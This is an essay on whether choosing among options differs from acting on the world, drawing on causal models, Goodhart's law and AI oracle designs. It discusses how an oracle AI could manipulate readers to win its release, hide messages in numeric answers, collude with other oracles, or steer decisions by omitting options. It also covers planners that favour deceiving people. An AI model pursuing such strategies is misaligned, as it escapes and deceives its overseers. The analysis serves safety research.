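# Whether selecting from a rich enough set of options amounts to intervening on the world

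## What selecting is, and how it differs from intervening

Selecting means scoring several available options and returning one of them. Intervening means setting something from outside, so that whatever depends on it changes too. A tenant who wants a warm room can read the thermometer in every room of a building and take the warmest, or take any room and turn up the radiator. Either way the tenant gets a warm room, but only turning up the radiator makes part of the building warmer than it was.

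The difference matters to people who work on AI safety because some of the designs they regard as cautious only select. The system scores a set of options, such as drafts, predictions or candidate programs, and returns the one with the best score. The argument for these designs is that they are safer than systems that act on the world, since looking at an option and picking it changes nothing.

There are decent reasons to think selecting is safer than acting. A system that acts gets one attempt at each moment and can't undo its mistakes, whereas a system that selects can go through a thousand terrible options and use only some computing time, because nobody carries them out. A person can also read the selected option before using it. And the options were possible before the system looked at them, so the worst it can return is the worst option in the set.

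That last reason depends on what the set contains. A set of ten paint shades contains nothing dangerous. But the set of all texts up to a thousand words long includes blackmail letters, working instructions for crimes and some extremely persuasive lies, and the set of all programs includes a few that would rewrite whatever is testing them. When the options are plans, answers that people read, or programs that run during the scoring, whether selection stays harmless depends on what exactly selecting leaves untouched. Answering that requires a clearer idea of what selecting is.

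### Simulated annealing and the heat-seeking missile

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) objects to grouping everything that reliably produces good results as "optimisation". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed measuring optimisation by the size of the target that a process hits within a space of possibilities, with a smaller target meaning a stronger optimiser. Demski objected that "space of possibilities" covers two quite different things.

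Demski's prototype of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm that makes random changes to a candidate solution, keeps the improvements, and accepts changes that make it worse less and less often as it runs. The candidate might be a set of weights for a neural network. The algorithm builds and evaluates many candidates before it outputs one. Demski identifies four features of such a process. It can try any option in the space, though it rarely has time to try them all. It gets direct feedback on the quality of each option it tries. An option's quality does not depend on which options the process tried earlier. Only the final output matters, so bad candidates along the way just waste time.

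His prototypical example of control is the targeting system of a heat-seeking missile. Control in this sense means steering a single course of events, in which each step affects what comes next and cannot be undone. The missile can sense and change direction, but it flies only one path, so it cannot hit a hillside and then try another. Each correction changes the missile's position and therefore which corrections are still possible, and the full result of the flight is known too late to be useful.

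Selecting and intervening also have to be evaluated differently. We can measure how much an annealing run gained by comparing its output with a random element of the same space. A guided missile takes only one of its possible flights, so any judgment of how well it did relative to the others depends on someone's account of what would have happened on them.

Real systems combine selection and control. A chess program is a controller, since every move in a game counts and can't be taken back, but it chooses each move by searching through many continuations in a model of the game, which is selection. According to Demski, putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to build a powerful controller. Selection can also contain control, as when an algorithm strategically chooses which candidate to test next, because it has a limited number of tests and can't recover a wasted one.

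Demski tried to define the difference between selection and control, but no definition satisfied him. Perfect feedback does not define selection, since ordinary training algorithms for neural networks work with imperfect feedback, and a thermostat could have flawless information about the room and still not search through anything. Requiring that each option be independent of earlier choices also fails. In a multi-armed bandit, the textbook problem of a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts, no pull changes the machines, yet Demski counts it as control because the gambler really wins or loses on every pull. His best candidate was the contrast between offline procedures, where only the end result counts, and online ones, where every step does. But natural selection is a clear case of selection, and it looks much more like an online process. He calls the dichotomy "more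 like a conceptual cluster than a fully formal distinction", and ends by wondering whether selection and control are two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of thing.

Demski also deliberately sets aside searches whose objective depends on the choices they make while running, remarking that this case does not seem very interesting for his purposes. That is reasonable in an essay on what optimisers are, but it is a serious omission for anyone asking whether selection is safe, because a candidate program that alters its own evaluator creates exactly such an objective.

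In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, John Wentworth (2021) redrew the line between control and selection by asking whether a search runs on the options themselves or on a model of them. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the one whose mass comes closest to a reference weight without exceeding it. They can carry the rocks to a balance one at a time, throw out any that outweigh the reference, and keep the best so far. Or they can weigh every rock beforehand, enter the masses in a spreadsheet and run the same algorithm on the numbers. Wentworth argues that people usually have this difference in mind when they contrast control with selection. A commenter objected that the spreadsheet is a physical thing too, so every search takes place in the world. The commenter is right, and the objection applies to scoring in general. Scoring an option is always a physical event, so saying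 that it "changes nothing" can only mean that it disturbs nothing anyone needs to care about.

### Filtering on a value and setting it

Statistics and the theory of causation have a sharper version of the contrast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) sets out the standard account. The probability of A given B is

Pr(A | B) = Pr(A and B) / Pr(B).

Conditioning on B means discarding every case in which B is false and checking how often A holds in the rest. This filters the cases without changing them. Intervening on a variable overrides whatever normally determines it and leaves the other causal relations in place.

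An intervention on a variable changes its effects but not its causes. In the encyclopedia's example, a gas grill's knob is at high, someone has pressed the igniter, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. If somebody instead forced the flame to low by other means, the meat would be rare, but the knob would still be at high because its position doesn't depend on the flame. Filtering cases by a variable's value can change the mix of its causes as well as its effects. Among all the evenings when a grill burned low, the knob will usually have been at low too.

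People seem to respect the difference even without training. *Seeing Versus Doing* (Waldmann and Hagmayer, 2005) reports four experiments in which participants learned how events were related only by observing them. Their later predictions about other events differed depending on whether they thought an event had merely been observed or had been brought about by someone.

To put numbers on the difference, suppose the tenant's building has 100 rooms. The true temperatures follow a bell curve around 20 degrees with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 2 degrees, and each thermometer has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The readings then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24 degrees. The largest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest reading should be about 25.6 degrees.

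The room with that reading is probably cooler than its thermometer shows. Real differences in temperature account for four fifths of the variance in the readings and thermometer error for the remaining fifth, so the room's expected true lead is four fifths of its apparent lead of 5.6 degrees. That puts its expected true temperature at about 24.5 degrees. The room had the highest reading partly because it is warm and partly because its thermometer reads high. It is still a good choice, since with perfect thermometers the tenant would have found a room only about half a degree warmer, at 25.0 degrees on average.

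Two other tenants each take a room at random instead of searching. One warms the thermometer with a hand until it shows 25.6, and the other turns up the radiator until the thermometer does.

| How the thermometer comes to show 25.6 degrees | Expected true temperature of the room |
|---|---|
| The tenant picks the highest of 100 readings | 24.5 |
| The tenant warms the thermometer in a random room | 20.0 |
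| The tenant turns up the radiator in a random room | 25.6 |

Warming the thermometer raises only the reading, because the reading is an effect of the room's temperature, and changing an effect does not change its cause. A radiator warms the room itself. It even does better than choosing a room by its reading, because the heated room was not chosen that way, so its thermometer's error is zero on average.

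### Which errors need an intervention

The reading is a proxy, a measured score that stands in for what somebody wants. Proxies become unreliable under pressure, a problem usually called Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separated four mechanisms that people group under this name. They define selection pressure as a rule that admits only states whose measured score exceeds some threshold, much like the rule the tenant applies. Then they ask which failures this rule can produce without any intervention.

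Selection produces two kinds of failure. Manheim and Garrabrant call one of them regressional, meaning that whoever selects for a proxy also selects for the proxy's error. The 1.1-degree gap between the best room's reading and its expected temperature is an example. They consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, and it is also fairly mild. If the building had 10,000 rooms, the highest reading would be about 28.6 degrees and that room's expected temperature about 26.9. The gap would widen to 1.7 degrees, but the tenant would be warmer than before.

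Extremal failure can be much worse. It happens when selection pushes into a region where the proxy no longer has its old relation to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind is stronger than they can withstand. In the building, suppose that one thermometer in 200 is faulty and shows 40 degrees whatever the room's temperature. The chance that at least one room has a faulty thermometer is about 39 per cent among 100 rooms and over 99 per cent among 1,000. If there is a faulty thermometer, it gives the highest reading, and the expected temperature of the winning room falls back to 20 degrees, the same as for a room picked at random. This failure becomes more likely just because the tenant looks at more rooms, without anyone tampering with a thermometer.

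Causal failure, by contrast, needs somebody to intervene. The purest type is what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, as when the tenant puts a hand round the thermometer or, in their own example, a teacher changes the test scores. They also describe a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to place windmills and builds so many that the windmills slow the wind. The model may have been entirely correct for a landscape without windmills, but the planner changed that landscape by building them. A mistaken causal picture does a different kind of harm when someone merely selects. If sunlight on the wall raises some of the readings and the tenant does not know it, the tenant will pick too many sunny walls, which amounts to one more source of error in the thermometers.

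Adversarial failure involves another party with different aims. An occupant who wants to sublet and knows that the tenant goes by the readings can hold a match under the thermometer. The tenant has still only looked and chosen, but the occupant offering one of the options has intervened. Manheim and Garrabrant tell the possibly legendary story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them.

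Selecting instead of acting therefore rules out the failures that come from the selector's own interventions on the score or the goal. It does not prevent regressional failure, extremal failure gets worse as the search widens, and the selector has no protection against options that come with an intervention of their own. The abstract of a conference talk, *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* (2026), points out that a correlation between a score and a target leaves open whether improving the score will keep improving the target as optimisation pressure grows, and treats this as a causal question. That is clearly right for somebody who trains a system to raise its score, because training acts on the system in a way that filtering does not. Somebody who only filters can rely on the correlation for longer, though the faulty thermometers show that it may fail in the tail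 of the distribution for them as well.

### Where influence can enter

So far, the only effect of the tenant's search has been to put one tenant in one room. Selection can be called pure when scoring the options changes nothing and the choice does not depend on what releasing an option would cause. Actual selection can fail to be pure in three places.

One is the effect of scoring, a change in the evaluator or the world caused by examining or running a candidate. Opening a hundred doors lets some heat out, so the rooms at the end of the corridor may be colder. Wentworth, listing what could go wrong with the spreadsheet, mentions a scale that loses its calibration as the weighing goes on, so that the ninetieth rock gets a different result than it would have if weighed first. That breaks Demski's condition that an option's quality should not depend on earlier choices. With rocks the damage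 is small and has no particular direction, but it can be larger or more systematic when the candidate is a program that runs on the same machine as its tests, or a text that a person evaluates by reading it.

The effect of release is a change that happens because somebody reads, follows or runs the chosen option. If the caretaker puts up a notice saying that room 47 is the warmest, thirty people may move into it and warm it further.

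Outcome feedback means using the effects of a released option to score it or to choose the next one. For example, a letting agent might recommend a room every morning, ask every evening how the client liked it, and adjust the next recommendation. The agent doesn't have to think about consequences on any particular morning, but together the mornings form a bandit problem, which Demski would class as control. Over the months the agent will drift towards whatever produces contented answers, which may be recommending warm rooms but may also be charming the client.

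Of the three, only the effect of release is unavoidable, because an output that affects no one is useless. Any notice on a wall is an intervention on the people who read it. If such an effect were enough, all selection would count as intervention, and so would a pocket calculator's output. The substantive question is whether the choice steers, that is, whether the process returns one option rather than another because of what releasing it would do.

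As a rough test, suppose the options and the facts they describe stay the same, and only what people would do with the options changes. If the process would still return the same option, its choice does not steer. A caretaker who goes by this morning's readings does not steer, because the notice would name room 47 whether thirty people moved in or none did. If the rule is instead to put up whichever notice will be most accurate at noon, after everyone has acted on it, the caretaker has to work out how much a crowd would warm each room. The caretaker may then choose a small room that was far from the hottest this morning, because thirty people would heat it faster than any other. The caretaker still only reads thermometers and picks a notice, but that choice now decides which room gets hot.

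An output that passes the test can still do harm. An accurate forecast that a bank will fail can start a run on it, even if whoever chose the forecast looked only at the bank's accounts. Passing does mean that the search does not aim at the harm, but this benefit is limited because selecting for a score also selects for whatever correlates with it. If the most convincing drafts tend to be the most misleading, a wider search for convincing drafts will turn up more misleading ones, even though nobody scored them for being misleading.

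Steering can also happen before anyone picks. A letting agent who shows a client only three of the hundred rooms has made most of the decision before the client reads a thermometer. *Towards Selection as Power* (De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), by two researchers at the bank Santander, uses "selection" more broadly than Demski does, to cover generating the options, deciding which to show, and framing them. The researchers describe an agent that may only make recommendations, each of which passes every rule the bank has set. A human officially makes the decision, but the agent can still steer it by leaving out permissible options that score badly on its own objective, or through the order and wording of those it shows. They argue that in regulated settings with irreversible decisions, this is often a bigger risk than bad reasoning. Their experiments mostly test a remedy. In simulated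 financial scenarios, an architecture they designed kept the agent from fixing the outcome with certainty, though the choices still tended to concentrate on some options. The results are little evidence of how often real agents steer this way, but the letting agent example is enough to show that such steering is possible.

By the same test, a search over plans steers by design, because the score of a plan is a forecast of what carrying it out would do. The search can steer even if the scoring takes place entirely inside a model and disturbs nothing. How far a choice can steer depends on the available options. A caretaker with three notices to pick from can warm one of three rooms, while someone choosing among all the things a notice could say can affect much more of the building.

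## What makes a set of options rich

A set of options can be rich because it contains many options, or because it contains options that have large effects once somebody reads, follows or runs them. Large sets often contain powerful options, but a set can have either property without the other. A catalogue of a million paint shades is very large, though no shade in it can do much harm. A signalman with a single lever has only two options, and one of them may send an express into a parked train.

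### Counting options in bits

The size of a set is usually measured in bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to single out one member. Ten questions can separate 2¹⁰ = 1,024 options, so a choice among 1,024 options is 10 bits, and doubling the set adds one bit. In general, a choice among N options is log₂ N bits.

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky measures the size of an optimiser's target in bits. He takes the fraction of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, and then the base-two logarithm of its reciprocal. *How to measure optimisation power* calculates that a one-in-a-million result is worth 19.9 bits, but questions whether the definition is rigorous, since it doesn't specify what a million random tries would be. If all entries in a list count equally, a selector can achieve at most 10 bits with 1,024 entries, by returning the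 best one.

Bits measure how narrow a choice is, not how much depends on it or how much the options differ. In Yudkowsky's example, a single switch decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, and forcing it into the right position takes one bit. Choosing between two 500-page manuals also takes one bit, even if they differ on every page.

### From yes or no to a program

The table gives rough counts for six kinds of option, in order of what the choice alone can bring about.

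| What the selector chooses | Number of options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| A probability to three decimal places | 1,001 | 10 |
| A chess move in a typical middlegame | about 35 | 5 |
| A paragraph of 100 words from a vocabulary of 1,024 | 1,024¹⁰⁰ | 1,000 |
| A plan of 20 steps, each one of 1,024 actions | 1,024²⁰ | 200 |
| A program of 1,000 bytes | 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ | 8,000 |

Most of the paragraphs and programs are gibberish, so the real number of bits is lower than these figures. Even so, the number of bits rises and falls across the examples, and a plan can do more than a paragraph despite having a fifth as many bits.

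A yes-or-no answer can only trigger what the asker has already arranged to do in response. Depending on the question, the effect can be as small as someone taking an umbrella or as large as a valley flooding after a dam is opened.

A number works in the same way with finer grades, but it can also carry information that nobody asked for. A four-digit PIN is one of 10,000 possibilities (13.3 bits), so a selector that knew one could reveal it in two probabilities, each given to three decimal places. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* discusses this problem for oracles, AI systems whose only output is answers to questions. It considers letting an oracle answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which would slow down any attempt to manipulate people. Allowing a probability with three figures makes it easier to hide a message, though the askers then need fewer follow-up questions.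 Repeated short answers have the same effect as a longer one, since a hundred yes-or-no answers carry 100 bits, enough to spell out 20 letters at five bits each.

A chess player choosing a move has a shorter list of options than someone giving a three-figure probability, but 40 moves add up to about 200 bits of choice. A chess program can use those choices to beat any human and still affect only the pieces on the board. Dovetail's *Domain-limited optimization* separates the strength of an optimising system from its domain, the part of the world it optimises. Dovetail, a research group, hopes to use this principle to build powerful systems safely. Chess programs make the idea plausible, but it is still a hypothesis, and chess is an easy case because the rules fix in advance what a move can be.

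When the options are paragraphs, the choice can give readers an idea for something they had not prepared to do. It can also teach, persuade or deceive them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle that scores its answers by how likely they are to come true may pick a phrasing that helps make its answer come true, if it has enough freedom in wording. It is uncertain how far text alone can move a determined reader. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* reports a role-playing experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a box and argued with people who would earn $10 if they refused to let him out. He persuaded them to release him in three of five attempts. Five rounds of a game are thin evidence about how trained staff would behave, but they show that conversation is sometimes enough to change a determined person's decision.

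Someone has to carry out a plan's steps, so what the plan can achieve depends on the abilities of whoever follows it. A government achieves more than a hobbyist by following the same twenty steps.

A program does not need a reader, because the computer carries it out. It can also keep selecting actions based on new information after it has been selected. Someone who picks one of two heating programs makes a one-bit choice, but that choice installs a controller that may then set the heating every minute for ten years.

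### What a short list protects against

A short list of options caps how much a selector can communicate. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) applies this limit to language-model agents, AI systems that can take actions as well as write. Before an agent's output takes effect, a filter reduces it to one of at most |D| + 1 permitted outputs, where D is a list declared in advance. Each message can therefore leak at most log₂(|D| + 1) bits, even if an attacker has taken over the model with a malicious prompt. With 1,023 entries in D, the limit is 10 bits per message.

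Restricting a selector to a few bits limits its influence only if the options themselves are harmless. If every entry on the list would be acceptable to release, no choice among them can do harm, however clever or hostile the selector is. If one entry would be catastrophic, a hostile selector will return it, whether the list has two entries or two million.

Short lists are still useful, mainly because people can check them. Someone can think through the consequences of 32 answers one by one, but not those of all possible paragraphs. A short list chosen at random is also unlikely to contain a harmful message when harmful messages are rare. If one message in a billion is harmful, a random list of 1,024 messages has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing a harmful one. (Similar arithmetic limits what selection among a small number of samples can do.) But the lists people find useful are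 not random. The messages most worth listing are those that readers will act on, and harmful messages are more common among them.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, based an oracle design on the short list. Researchers still propose oracles. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) discusses "Scientist AI", which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a system without goals of its own that would form theories about the world and use them to answer questions. The paper also cites the older objection that isolating an oracle gives little protection if its aims conflict with those of its users.

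Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about those aims. Their oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent and chooses whatever output brings the highest reward. At least one possible output, called e, would eventually lead people to release the oracle from its confinement. Release brings the highest reward of all, so an oracle that can output anything will output e. They propose two remedies. A counterfactual oracle chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. A low-bandwidth oracle has its answers read, but it must choose them from a list L of permitted answers, and its designers have made sure that e is not on the list.

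In the most extreme version, L contains only "yes" and "no". For more general questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating K, the size of the smallest message that could do harm, and permitting only messages shorter than K. The length limit is the weakest part of the design because it uses a message's length to estimate what it can do. A single bit is enough to do harm if the reader is ready to open a dam in response, while a long list of prime numbers may be harmless. The right K depends on the reader and what they are ready to do, and it could change from one question to the next.

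The list supplies part of the question, and a reward supplies the rest. In one of their examples, L is a list of companies and the implied question is which company's shares will do best over the coming week. The reward for naming company o is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the place in which company o finishes. With 32 companies, naming the best one earns 1, naming the second earns about 0.97 and naming the last earns nothing.

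This is outcome feedback. The askers act on the answer before they work out the reward, so naming a company may raise its share price, and an oracle that anticipates this has a reason to choose a company for the effect of naming it. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. They think the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it, since the oracle then determines the outcome more than it describes it. So the low-bandwidth oracle can steer events through its choice, and the design relies on every entry on the list leading to a tolerable outcome.

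Checking each entry separately may not establish even that. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered prizes for safe and useful questions to put to oracles, gives the example of a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects, which takes about 20 bits. The oracle names one project, the funder backs it and another picked at random, and a year later the oracle earns its reward if the funder judges its project to have done better. A commenter described how a list of this kind could go wrong. Suppose a hostile AI is about to emerge and one course of action on the list would stop it. If the hostile AI would give the oracle the maximum reward after taking over, the oracle does best by recommending something else. The harm then comes from the option it passes over, even if every project it recommends is respectable.

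### When safe answers combine

A low-bandwidth oracle also has to be episodic, meaning that it optimizes only for the reward on its next answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are each safe but together lead to its release.

Several oracles with one question each raise the same problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle then chooses from 32 safe messages (L in the paper's notation), but the reader receives one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 combined messages (L × L), which nobody has shown to be safe.

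This can happen without any scheming. Suppose a pharmacist has 32 medicines, each safe to take alone. They form 496 possible pairs, some of which may be dangerous, and testing each medicine alone would not reveal which.

The danger is greater with oracles, because they may look for the bad pairs. If the designers can only judge the answer once both halves are in, each oracle can contribute half of a message that gets them both released, and both get more reward than they would for a correct answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the designers to check and reward each answer before asking the next question. The first oracle supplies 5 bits, and the designers verify them, give the reward and shut it down before starting the second. Such oracles are best suited to questions that break into small parts whose answers people can verify one at a time.

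Under this rule, the first oracle has no reason to cheat, because it loses the reward if its half is wrong and gains nothing from a later release. The combined messages are still not safe, because the reader already knows the first half when the second oracle answers, so each of the second oracle's 32 options completes a 10-bit message. Suppose exactly one of the 1,024 combined messages is dangerous. Two colluding oracles can always deliver it. With separate checking, the second oracle can deliver it only if the correct first half matches the first half of the dangerous message, which has a one in 32 chance if all first halves are equally likely. That is a large improvement, but it shrinks as the questions continue, because the reader remembers every earlier answer. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends resetting an oracle after each run to guard against long-term plans,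 but this doesn't erase the reader's memory.

### The Outcome Pump

The examples so far all have a gap between choosing an option and its taking effect, during which a reader can ignore the answer or a funder can change their mind. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an imaginary device without this gap, the Outcome Pump, which contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If its owner specifies heads and flips a coin, the coin comes up heads. In the story, physicists say that futures containing a reset are inconsistent and never happen, so nobody lives through the discarded ones. The pump determines which future occurs without pushing on anything.

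The owner can also give different futures different chances of a reset. If heads has a 99 per cent chance of a reset and tails a 1 per cent chance, the odds go from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. This is the same filtering as conditioning on an event. If k(w) is the chance that the pump keeps future w, the probability of w after filtering is

Pr(w | kept) = Pr(w) k(w) / Σ Pr(w′) k(w′),

with the sum running over all possible futures w′.

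In the story, the owner uses a wheelchair and their mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump does not understand English, so the owner identifies her with a photograph and asks for futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The further away she gets, the lower the chance of a reset. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air. The filter would favour this outcome because it moves her away from the centre.

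| Future | Chance beforehand | Chance that the pump keeps it | Chance after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | about 99% | 1 in a trillion | almost 0 |
| Firefighters carry her 20 metres | 1% | 1 in a million | 1% |
| An explosion throws her 100 metres | 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 99% |

If the owner had only asked for her to be outside, and the pump had kept both of the last two futures with certainty, the chances would be 99 per cent for the firefighters and 1 per cent for the explosion, instead of the reverse. Selecting for greater distance makes the rare explosion the likely result.

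Two attempts at safety in the story also fail. If the owner rules out explosions, the mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it almost always rejects futures in which the owner presses it. But an overseer cannot reliably veto options that also determine whether the overseer can object. A future in which the owner dies before reaching the button passes the filter just as well as one in which the owner is content, and in the story a burning beam falls on the owner first.

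In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky says that the story is about the complexity of what people want and that the example is not about an AI. But the story also shows that selection can be control. The pump has the main features that Demski attributes to selection in *Selection vs Control*, since every future is open to it, it gets direct feedback on the one it scores, and failed attempts have no consequences. Yet it steers the only course of events that anyone will live through. It can also change earlier events that an intervention would leave alone. If somebody forces a grill's flame to low, the knob stays at high, but a pump set to require a low flame would usually get it through somebody turning the knob. When the options are whole futures, selection is control by construction, because choosing a future makes it happen.

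### Messages and futures

The pump gets this power from its time machine. Ordinary selectors don't have one, and only return a text or a program whose effects depend on the rest of the world. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes the difference by separating the set of actions from the set of outcomes and giving each action a probability distribution over outcomes. For the pump, the two sets are the same. For an oracle, an action is a message m, and releasing it leads to future w with probability Pr(w | m).

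This limits the oracle but not the pump. The pump can make a one-in-a-hundred future nearly certain, while a selector of messages can make a future no more likely than its most effective message would. If the pump's owner had an oracle instead, the right text to the fire brigade might raise the chance of a rescue from 1 per cent to 60, but no text could make it certain. A text could set off the gas main only if someone or something that received it did so. As long as only people receive the messages, the oracle can influence events only through their decisions.

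But limiting the number of bits in a message does not limit how improbable its effects can be. Suppose an oracle may only tell a dam's operator to open the gates or keep them shut, and that without the oracle the chance of the gates opening this week is one in a million. By choosing "open", the oracle makes a one-bit choice that brings about an event of about 20 bits, measured against what would have happened otherwise. It can do this because engineers have built the dam and the operator obeys.

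A program that selects messages is also more like the pump if its choices steer what happens. If it forecasts what would happen after people read each candidate paragraph and scores the forecast, it does roughly what the pump does, but only among the futures that readers will bring about. Plans come closest to the pump's options, because a plan describes a future and whoever follows it tries to make that future happen.

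## The danger in a plan that nobody has carried out yet

A system that only proposes plans scores a set of them and returns the best, and a person decides what to do with it. Several writers on AI safety think such a system could be nearly as dangerous as one that acts. In their view, the danger comes from searching hard for a plan that works, and both kinds of system do that.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early version of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter that compares oracles, tools and genies (systems that carry out commands). He warned that a powerful enough search might find a solution that its users never intended. Yudkowsky pressed a stronger version on Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, in a long written debate in 2021, and two forum writers, Raemon and Veedrac, each tried to restate it the year after. Put together, the argument runs like this:

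1. A plan that would achieve a hard goal has to overcome the obstacles to it, and people who would object are often among them.
2. A search that scores plans by predicted success will therefore favour plans that deal with those people effectively.
3. When somebody carries out the chosen plan, it has its full effect, whatever that person had in mind.
4. So the search can lead to disaster even if the system running it has no goals of its own.

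### Hard goals and the people in the way

Some goals fail if a single person refuses to cooperate. Suppose a water company needs every landowner in a valley to sell before it can build a reservoir. Under an open plan, it shows them the flood maps, and each landowner has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing. Under a secretive plan, it withholds the maps until they have signed, which raises the chance to 99 per cent. If the landowners decide independently, the chance that all n sell is 0.95ⁿ under the open plan and 0.99ⁿ under the secretive one.

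| Landowners who must agree | Open plan succeeds | Secretive plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

A search that scores these plans only by their chance of success will pick the secretive one whenever there is anyone to deceive. With one landowner, secrecy improves the odds so little that a small drawback to it would reverse the choice. With a hundred, the secretive plan is about sixty times as likely to work. The calculation doesn't include how the company or the planner feels about landowners.

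In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022), Raemon reconstructs a conversation in which Wentworth uses the example of a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Wentworth claims that most of the plans that might work involve acquiring resources, and that most of those acquire them in ways that conflict with what people value. He reasons that a rule like "get whatever the goal requires" takes few bits to specify, while a full description of what people value takes very many, so few plans that fit the rule will happen to fit the description as well. Wentworth stresses that he is only describing a list, and that nobody in the example has chosen or acted on a plan.

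He gives no count, and it is hard to see how anyone could. The share of harmful plans would depend on how the plans are weighted, and a list of every possible plan has no natural weighting. But the argument requires the best-scoring plans to be harmful, not most plans, because a search returns the top of the list. The reservoir example shows how the best-scoring plans can be harmful even when secretive plans are rare.

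Ngo answered by applying the same argument to other goals, replacing curing cancer with beating a chess grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's, proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics), founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The conclusion is false for chess, since programs beat grandmasters without harming anyone. Ngo was willing to suppose that it holds for taking over the galaxy, but he wanted to know why curing cancer should also count as dangerous. People are bad at chess because evolution did not shape them for it, and they may be bad at curing cancer for the same reason. If so, a system with less agency than a human might beat them at both.

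One commenter suggested that a task's safety depends mostly on how easy it is and how isolated it is from the world. On that view, a safe system could probably prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is hard but isolated, but probably couldn't found the company. Other commenters pointed to the options a system can choose from. A chess program can return only legal moves, and its programmers can state exactly what counts as winning, whereas a general planner could return anything. One commenter imagined such a planner telling its user to ask the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, so that he realises the user knows about his affair and loses on purpose. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, remarked that a person who had to win at chess would buy a copy of Stockfish, a chess program, instead of learning the game.

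Ngo did not think this settled the matter. He was asking about the first system that can do a given task, and the fact that a highly capable agent would misbehave on almost any task is little evidence of how that system would behave.

The point about options still answers part of his question. If no option involves acting on people, no plan can succeed by getting around them, as in the row with zero landowners. Chess and theorem-proving are like this, but curing cancer is only partly so. Choosing which of a million molecules to test in a dish resembles chess, whereas planning the trials, funding and approvals resembles the reservoir, and nobody knows how much of the work could be done like chess. So the argument's opening step looks sound for goals that depend on many people's consent, and weak for goals that designers can isolate from people.

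### What the score rewards

In the debate, Ngo proposed a system that takes a description of a situation and a goal, and writes a plan for people to look at. He compared it to the visual cortex, which is impressively good at recognising objects but doesn't choose them for the sake of any result. He asked why a planning system couldn't choose plans in the same way.

Yudkowsky replied that this was like asking for "nonwet water", because a plan is a path from the present to some outcome, so a system that reliably picks good plans is picking by outcome, however it works inside. Both men called this consequentialism, meaning the choice of actions by their results, not the moral theory of that name. Yudkowsky also doubted that having a person pass on the system's output makes much difference. If a system designs nanomachines, he saw no obvious gain in safety from having people read its DNA sequences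 and retype them into an email to the laboratory, instead of letting the system send them directly.

A designer could try to change what the score rewards, for example by having people rate the plans and training the system to earn high ratings. Yudkowsky answers that the system is then searching for ways to get people to approve, which is also an outcome. If the designer avoids this and gets exactly what they asked for, the system searches for plans that work, and the table above applies.

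Another option, which Ngo favoured, is to score plans on their own properties, such as whether they defer to the user. This would remove the bias towards getting round objectors. If every plan that conceals something scored zero, the search would return the open plan for the reservoir. But with a hundred landowners that plan works about once in 170 attempts, so the company would give up nearly all its chance of success. Somebody would also have to define concealment well enough to withstand a search for loopholes.

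Ngo then asked whether training could produce a planner that spends 99 per cent of its effort on the problem and 1 per cent on managing the people who will follow the plan. He thought this more likely if the planner may only write short, high-level plans. Yudkowsky said that 1 per cent would be lethal if it was enough to complete a single thought about how to kill the operators. As an example of a short plan, he jokingly offered a one-line command that prints a message telling Ngo to save the world. This plan is safe because it leaves all the difficult work to the reader. But people only need a machine's plan if they couldn't easily have written it themselves, and the part they couldn't have written is usually the hardest for them to check.

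Before any further training, a language model imitates human writing. If asked for ways to fund a school trip, it will suggest raffles and cake sales, since that is what people suggest. Its proposals are mostly ordinary, and the secretive reservoir plan may never appear. Ngo cited GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as some evidence that a system can do a range of reasoning tasks without being much of an agent.

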